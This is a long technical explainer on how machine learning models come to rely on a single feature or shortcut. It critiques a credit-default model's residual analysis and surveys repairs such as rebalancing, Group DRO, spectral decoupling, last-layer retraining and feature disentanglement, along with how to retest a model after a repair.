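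Whether 0.25 is a sensible cutoff depends on the costs. In the 2020 comparison, Hall assumed that a lender gains 20,000 by accepting a customer who pays, loses 20,000 by rejecting one, loses 100,000 by accepting a defaulter, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting a defaulter. Accepting a customer with default risk p is then worth 20,000(1 − p) − 100,000p on average, and rejecting them is worth −20,000(1 − p). These values are equal at p = 2/7, or about 29%. On these assumptions, rejecting 1,000 typical level-2 customers costs the lender 5.8 million, and accepting them all costs 65 million.

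The same reasoning explains the model's low accuracy at level 1, where it would be right more often if it flagged nobody. The average risk there is 32.5%, slightly above the break-even point, so a lender with these costs should flag many customers who will pay.

At level 0, the model may miss defaulters because they look like the other customers. Only 12.1% of customers at this level default, and a model that correctly gave them all a 12% risk would flag none of them. But the credit model finds some of the riskier ones, since 34.5% of those it flags at level 0 default. It must be using other columns, because these customers all have the same PAY_0.

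PAY_0 doesn't clearly explain the largest residual either. Hall used Shapley values to divide that customer's log loss among the inputs. The latest payment contributed most (0.61), followed by the credit limit (0.40), the previous payment (0.35) and PAY_0 (0.31). Hall allowed that the model might rely too heavily on repayment statuses or might lack information about such customers.

### What the residual trees measure

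Hall's other argument was that the residuals contained strong patterns, so there was still signal left in them. If a second model can predict the first one's errors, the first has presumably missed something. Hall trained one small decision tree on the residuals of customers who paid and another on those of customers who defaulted. Both fitted well, with an R² of about 0.89.

This doesn't follow, because Hall separated the customers by outcome first. Among those who paid, the residual is −ln(1 − p), which depends only on the model's own prediction. A tree that predicts it is imitating the model, and would fit well even if the model were perfect. Suppose 70% of late customers and 10% of the others default, no other information is available, and a model predicts exactly these risks:

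| Customer | Predicted risk | Residual if they pay | Residual if they default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late | 70% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Not late | 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Among customers with the same outcome, a tree that splits only on whether the customer was late predicts every residual exactly, so its R² is 1, even though no model could improve on the credit model's predictions. A valid check keeps both outcomes together and uses the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus p as the tree's target. In this example, that difference averages zero for both late and on-time customers, so the tree's R² is 0.

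The same problem affects the rule that Hall extracted from the first tree. According to the rule, residuals are highest for customers who are at least two months behind in September, were also late in May and June, and had a small bill in August. Hall suggested treating the model as likely to be wrong about such customers. But the tree was trained only on customers who paid. If 75% of all customers who match the rule go on to default, the model is right about three quarters of them.

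A test in the companion notebook has a related flaw, because it changed customers' repayment status but kept their outcomes fixed. When Hall raised PAY_0 from 0 to 2 for customers who had paid, their average residual rose from 0.17 to 0.81. Hall described this as a mechanism for error, but any model that treats lateness as a sign of default would do worse on such data.

### Changing one customer's status

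Direct edits give better evidence of reliance. In the teaching notebook, Hall changed PAY_0 alone for the customers with the lowest and highest predicted risk:

| Customer | Original status | New status | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk | Carries a balance | Two months late | 3.8% → 58.9% |
| Highest risk | Three months late | Paid on time | 90.7% → 67.2% |

Changing PAY_0 was sufficient to get the safest customer flagged. The riskiest customer had been two months behind in each of the previous five months and stayed flagged when PAY_0 was changed, so the original status was not necessary for that flag. Hall called the first result problematic and added that four test cases (the other two changed the customer's sex) are far too few for a real model.

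One customer in the test data had the same repayment history as in the first edit, so the edit is not as unrealistic as it may look. This customer was two months late in September after carrying a balance for five months, had a predicted risk of 59.5%, and did default. Changing PAY_0 to −2 would have lowered the prediction to 15.1%, below the cutoff. This supports Hall's worry about manipulation, although the lender normally records repayment status, so a customer would have to tamper with the record or pay the bill to change it.

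PAY_0 is also a plausible predictor. Lateness in September precedes the default and is a likely sign of financial trouble, so the column is neither an obvious leak nor an accident of data collection. In Hall's 2020 comparison, boosted models using only the six repayment statuses reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.76, against 0.78 to 0.79 with all 19 non-demographic inputs. Repayment history therefore provides most of the predictive information in this table. Shifting weight from PAY_0 to older statuses would give little protection in a recession that hit people with good records, because all six columns would indicate low risk.

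### Tests that would decide the matter

Shuffling PAY_0, and then everything except PAY_0, would show how much the model relies on it. To find out whether that reliance is excessive, a developer needs tests on which a justified weight and an excessive one give different results:

| Test on new customers | If PAY_0 has too much weight | If its weight is justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare average predictions with default rates at each level | Predictions are too high for late customers and too low for others | They match |
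| Train a second model on level-2 customers only | It ranks their risk better than the original does | It does no better |
| Compare with a model that gives PAY_0 less weight, on data from a recession | The original loses more accuracy | It loses no more |

A developer could run the first two tests on Hall's data, with some customers held back. The third needs data from another period, since this table covers only six months and one month's defaults. Deliberately damaging the inputs is a partial substitute. Maurino (2025) did this with credit-risk data in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models* and found that robustness depended on the type and severity of the damage, so a developer would need to try several kinds.

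### Hall's remedies

The two 2019 notebooks propose several repairs:

- collect more informative data;
- hide some values of PAY_0 during training, or penalise complexity more heavily (regularisation);
- retrain without the customers who have extreme residuals, or without inputs that contribute more to the errors than to the predictions;
- edit the finished model;
- add rules that recognise risky cases and send them to another model or a person, or replace some of their values with blanks;
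- blend the boosted and linear predictions where the linear model does better.

Some of these could backfire. Hall considered removing several inputs, including the August and July repayment statuses, but without those the model would probably rely on PAY_0 even more. Blanking out PAY_0 when the model is in use is riskier still, because the training data had no missing values and the companion notebook shows that the model treats a blank like level −2, the safest. The average predicted risk was 16.5% when every test customer's status was blank and 55.7% when everyone was two months late, so blanking out a late customer's status could make that customer look safe.

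In his teaching notebook, Hall tried one fix, adding a column that measured how much a customer's bills varied over six months. The AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.783, and the log loss stayed at 0.432. The small gain may not be due to the column, because Hall also allowed deeper trees and changed how many columns each tree could use. The retrained model still relied heavily on PAY_0, since it produced the jump from 3.8% to 58.9%. Hall concluded that a meaningful improvement would require information missing from the table, such as each customer's debt-to-income ratio over time.

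## Correcting single-feature dependence

The repair depends on why a model relies on the feature. A leaked column must be removed, while a legitimate cause, such as the temperature of the vaccine refrigerator, needs a second thermometer rather than a new training method. Most research on repairs concerns shortcuts, where the developer wants the model to use a core feature instead. Developers can't identify the core feature from the training data alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a 2022 result that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. Every shortcut repair therefore needs outside information, such as labels for the shortcut, a small balanced dataset, or edits that leave the correct answer unchanged.

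### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of this research uses a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, the background matches the bird 95% of the time:

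| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of these pictures correctly but get all 240 mismatched ones wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to minimise its average loss. It scored 97.0% on average and 63.7% on its worst group, so it relied too much on the background but also used the bird.

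### Changing the data

Deleting the feature and retraining fixes data leakage, but it works poorly when the feature is a proxy and other columns contain the same information, as relationship status did for gender in the census data that Datta and colleagues used.

Removing a spurious feature can also do harm. Alavi cites a 2021 regression study in which doing so lowered accuracy and affected some groups more than others. This can happen with a suppressor variable, such as a feature that measures noise, which looks irrelevant by itself but which the model may need.

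Rebalancing keeps the feature but changes how often each combination of feature and label appears in training. The crudest version discards images until these groups are all the same size, which for Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that this method still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

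Another version keeps all the data and shows the model examples from the rare groups more often. Sagawa and colleagues found that this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 66.4% to 64.8% on MNLI, where negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". They suspect that training overemphasised the rarest group. Balancing one feature at a time also leaves shortcuts made up of several features, as in Schwartz and Stanovsky's example of four phrases.

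A developer can also edit the examples. Replacing the background of every training picture at random, while keeping the bird and the label, makes the background useless as a predictor. Alavi tested such edits on several benchmarks, including UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. *ExMap* (2024) describes its 8,000 training images, which contain two shortcuts, the background and a second object. These are the worst-group accuracies:

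| Benchmark | Standard training | Exact edits | Edits by an image generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% |

Exact edits are possible on the first two benchmarks because their pictures have separate layers. For ordinary photographs, a developer has to use an image generator and a second program to check its edits. Only 14–43% of the edits that passed this check changed the background from one type to the other.

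Edits that damage the core feature are worse than edits that do nothing. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, replacing only the backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, that accuracy fell to 63.4%. Alavi recommends inspecting a random sample of each type of edit before training.

Gains on text were smaller. Training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentence pairs raised accuracy on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut, from 59.0% to 64.7%. Alavi also cites earlier studies in which counterfactual text data was ineffective or harmful.

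### Changing the training objective

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over models θ: max over groups g of E[loss(θ) | group g]

The algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight and repeats four steps:

1. Take a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss.
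3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network, with a larger step if the example's group has a larger weight.

The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard training | Rare groups shown more often | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
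| MNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

The average falls because most examples fit the shortcut, and on those the shortcut really does help.

Group DRO works well only if the network is kept from memorising its training data. A large network can fit every training example, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has no worst group to improve. With ordinary settings on CelebA, Group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while standard training fell to 37.8%. The penalty alone is not enough, because a network that can't fit every example and is trained to minimise average loss fits the rare group worst.

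Feature dropout needs no group labels. It hides a feature in a random share of the training examples, as Hall suggested for PAY_0. The network can't use the hidden feature to predict those examples correctly, so they keep producing a gradient for the other features.

This prepares a model for a missing value but not for a misleading one. In the mole example, a model trained with the camera pattern sometimes hidden would use the mole's shape when the pattern is missing. But the combination of light and camera would still outweigh the shape whenever both are visible, so the model would do badly at the East clinic.

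*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. If m is the log-odds that the network gives the correct label, the loss for one example becomes

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ/2)m²

Without the second term, the network can always lower its loss by making m larger, and the easiest way is to give more weight to a feature it already uses. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at m = 1.63, or 84% confidence, and rises beyond that. The best solution gives every example about the same moderate score, including those the shortcut gets wrong, so training favors learning other features.

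On CelebA, a variant of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant didn't use gender labels in its loss, but it required tuning four settings.

In another experiment, they trained networks on coloured digits and then reversed the link between colour and label. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits, though they chose the settings using the test data. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the shortcut. On blank coloured pictures, it followed the colour as often as the original network did, but with less confidence, so a digit's shape could override the colour.

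A more forceful approach erases whatever the network learns easily. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) attaches a small auxiliary network to one of the main network's early or middle layers. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the features available there. The algorithm then freezes it and changes the layers below until it gives every class the same probability. Alternating these two steps removes easily extracted features and leaves the later layers to find others.

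The sieve raised accuracy from 52.5% to 88.0% on the CelebA pictures that conflict with the gender shortcut. It also raised accuracy from 35.3% to 65.8% on a dataset of human activities whose test pictures have unfamiliar backgrounds, such as ice instead of rock for climbing.

The sieve helped much less on the digit-and-photograph images that Shah and colleagues used. When the photograph was the intended feature and the digit was random, accuracy was 62.4% with the sieve and 58.1% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Tiwari and Shenoy also warn that the easy feature is sometimes the right one. They therefore use validation data to decide how much to erase, so the result depends on whether those data represent the intended task.

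### Retraining the last layer

A neural network classifier computes features in its earlier layers, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. If the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, a developer can keep the earlier layers and replace only the last one. Kirichenko and colleagues do this by fitting a logistic regression to the network's features on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

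| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Another test shows why this works. Replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test pictures with plain grey, without retraining the network, raised its worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network that had never been trained on birds against mismatched backgrounds reached 94%. These networks could recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds had more influence on their predictions.

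Much of that ability came from pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. A network trained on ImageNet but not Waterbirds reached 88.7% once it had a new last layer. With the same change, a network trained only on Waterbirds, starting from random weights, went from 6.9% to 53.9%. On CelebA, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0%, so it must have learned to recognise hair colour from CelebA itself.

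Alavi found the same limit with pictures of cats and dogs that contained four artificial shortcuts. In a network trained from scratch, replacing the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, and retraining the whole network on edited pictures gave 71.3%. Networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer, so an option between these two is to use features from every layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy with this method.

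### Using explanations and internal features

Some repairs act on an explanation of the model. A developer marks the part of each input that the model shouldn't use, such as the hospital tag on an X-ray, and adds a penalty whenever an attribution method assigns importance to it. One common form of the loss is

loss = error on the label + λ Σ (gradient of the output for each forbidden pixel)²

The penalty is only as reliable as the attribution method. Clark and colleagues found that a heat map can highlight a watermark that the network ignores. Replacing the whole tag may also change the output even if the gradient is small.

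*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses attributions to create training examples. For a picture of a goose, the method searches for regions whose removal pushes the network towards a similar class, such as a coot. It selects regions whose removal weakens the prediction of "goose" without changing the predicted class, and blurs them. It then trains the network on the altered picture with the original label, so that the network has to use the remaining evidence.

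This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4% to 77.1% with features from CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same objects, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 49.7%. With a ResNet-101 network, accuracy rose only 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and hardly changed on ImageNet.

Using the researchers' method to choose the masked regions raised accuracy on ImageNet-R only to 34.8%. Most of the large gain appeared when they changed how they filled the masks. They didn't test the new filling on randomly chosen regions, so it isn't clear how much the attributions contributed. The method also hides legitimate features, such as a goose's head, as readily as shortcuts. It addresses a model's reliance on too few sources of evidence, but doesn't steer the model towards the legitimate ones.

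Other methods change the model's internal features. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, splits a language model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. The person picks out features that are irrelevant to the task, such as those for gender in a classifier of occupations, and the method switches them off. SHIFT doesn't require a dataset in which gender and occupation are unrelated, but the person has to recognise every feature that should be switched off, and a feature may mix gender with information the task needs.

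Feature disentanglement instead separates the two kinds of information during training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. Each splits the network's internal representation into a part z₁ that predicts the disease and a part z₂ that predicts the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them:

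loss = error on both labels + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

They used handwritten digits with line thickness as the shortcut, chest X-rays with the patient's sex, and retinal scans with an artificial filter. In training, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. In the hardest test, it conflicted with the label 95% of the time. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in that test, where 50 is chance, and how accurately a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from z₁:

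| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex readable from z₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76% |
| Penalty and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did nearly as well as the combination, though it left more information about sex in z₁. A network can contain this information without using it, so its presence doesn't show that the network relies on sex, but later fine-tuning could lead the network to use it. The penalty alone barely helped on the X-rays, probably because two parts that predict strongly correlated labels can't also be independent. But a different penalty, based on an estimate of mutual information, scored 85 without rebalancing.

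All the methods in the table need a label for the shortcut, and they are unnecessary when the shortcut is only mildly correlated with the class label. On the digits, no method was much better than standard training until the shortcut matched the class label in more than 85% of the training images.

### When one shortcut replaces another

The main objection to these repairs is that suppressing one shortcut can make a model more dependent on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues described this problem in *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the paper that introduced UrbanCars.

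Alavi explains the effect with a model that adds independent pieces of evidence in log-odds. Suppose a car's shape indicates its type correctly 80% of the time (1.4 in log-odds), the background 90% (2.2) and the second object 85% (1.7). The table gives the total score for the correct answer when the car's shape indicates the correct type. A negative score means the model is wrong.

| Which shortcuts mislead | Original model | Object neutralised | Both neutralised |
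| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Object only | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Background only | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Both | −2.5 | −0.8 | 1.4 |

Neutralising the object makes the model fail on pictures with a misleading background, which it previously got right. The background's weight is unchanged, but the object and the car's shape together outweighed it, and the shape alone does not. The worst score still improves from −2.5 to −0.8, and Alavi proved that in this kind of model worst-group accuracy never falls as edits neutralise more shortcuts. In a richer network, training could also increase the weight of the remaining shortcut.

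Alavi's experiments on the watermarked version of Waterbirds follow this pattern:

| Shortcuts neutralised | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

The losses of four to six points are much smaller than the gains in the worst group. Losses can be larger when there are more shortcuts. In a network with eight shortcuts, neutralising four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. On UrbanCars, Alavi tested "just train twice", a method that retrains with more weight on the first model's mistakes. It closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the second object to 16.4 points.

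*MiMu* (2025) describes the reverse effect. Models relied less on the background when the training pictures also contained a watermark shortcut, so the two shortcuts partly substituted for each other. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists interactions between shortcuts as an open problem for language models.

A developer doesn't always have to neutralise every shortcut. In Alavi's model, the core feature only has to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined. The car's shape (1.4) would outweigh one remaining shortcut that is right 75% of the time (1.1), but two such shortcuts would together outweigh the shape.

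### Why a repaired model may not use interactions

A high worst-group accuracy shows that a model gets the right answer when the known shortcut misleads. It doesn't show how the model combines its features. Here are three possible scoring rules for Waterbirds, where a positive score means "waterbird":

| Picture | Bird only | Bird plus background | Bird and background interact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
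| Waterbird on water | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Waterbird on land | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Landbird on water | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four-point difference | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first rule is the best of the three for this task, and it depends on a single feature if the whole bird counts as one. The correction that helps most on Waterbirds is therefore to use one feature instead of two.

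The networks researchers have examined look more like the second rule. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score of a Waterbirds picture was approximately the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. They measured this before any repair, but a new last layer changes only the weights of the final sum, so the repaired network probably adds the two as well. In Alavi's networks with four shortcuts, the effects of changing each shortcut separately predicted accuracy when several changed at once, with an R² of 0.996. This held across networks trained with every possible selection of edits.

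### Retesting after a repair

A developer has to repeat the reliance tests on a repaired model to find out what it uses. UrbanCars allows a clean version of these tests because the car, background and second object in each picture are separate layers. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes three matched copies of each picture with the car unchanged: one with a new background, one without the second object, and one with both changes. The original and its copies are also the inputs for a four-point test of whether the two shortcuts interact.

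Several details determine whether such a retest can be trusted:

- **Measure the score as well as the decision.** With eight redundant shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer because the others outvoted it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcut in three of Alavi's five runs, while a test based on the score found all eight.
- **Include placebo edits.** Any large edit can move an extreme score. When Alavi compared background swaps with minor pixel changes, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless swaps, such as one land scene for another. Using harmless swaps as the baseline removed these false alarms.
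- **Report every combination.** Four yes-or-no shortcuts give 16 groups, and a single worst-group figure hides which of them became worse.
- **Change related features together.** If a lender retrained the credit model without PAY_0, it should shuffle the five remaining repayment statuses as a block, because they could jointly take over its role.

These tests can show that a shortcut no longer influences the model. To show that the model uses an interaction the task requires, the developer has to vary the core features themselves. For example, the developer can test the sentiment classifier on otherwise identical reviews containing "amazing", "not amazing", "awful" and "not awful". The classifier should get all four right, which it could not do with a purely additive score. For larger inputs, the developer can replace the model with its closest additive version, as in EMAP, and measure how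 much accuracy drops on examples where the features conflict. If the drop appears only after the repair, and also appears on data from a new source, that would be good evidence that the model has learned to combine the features.
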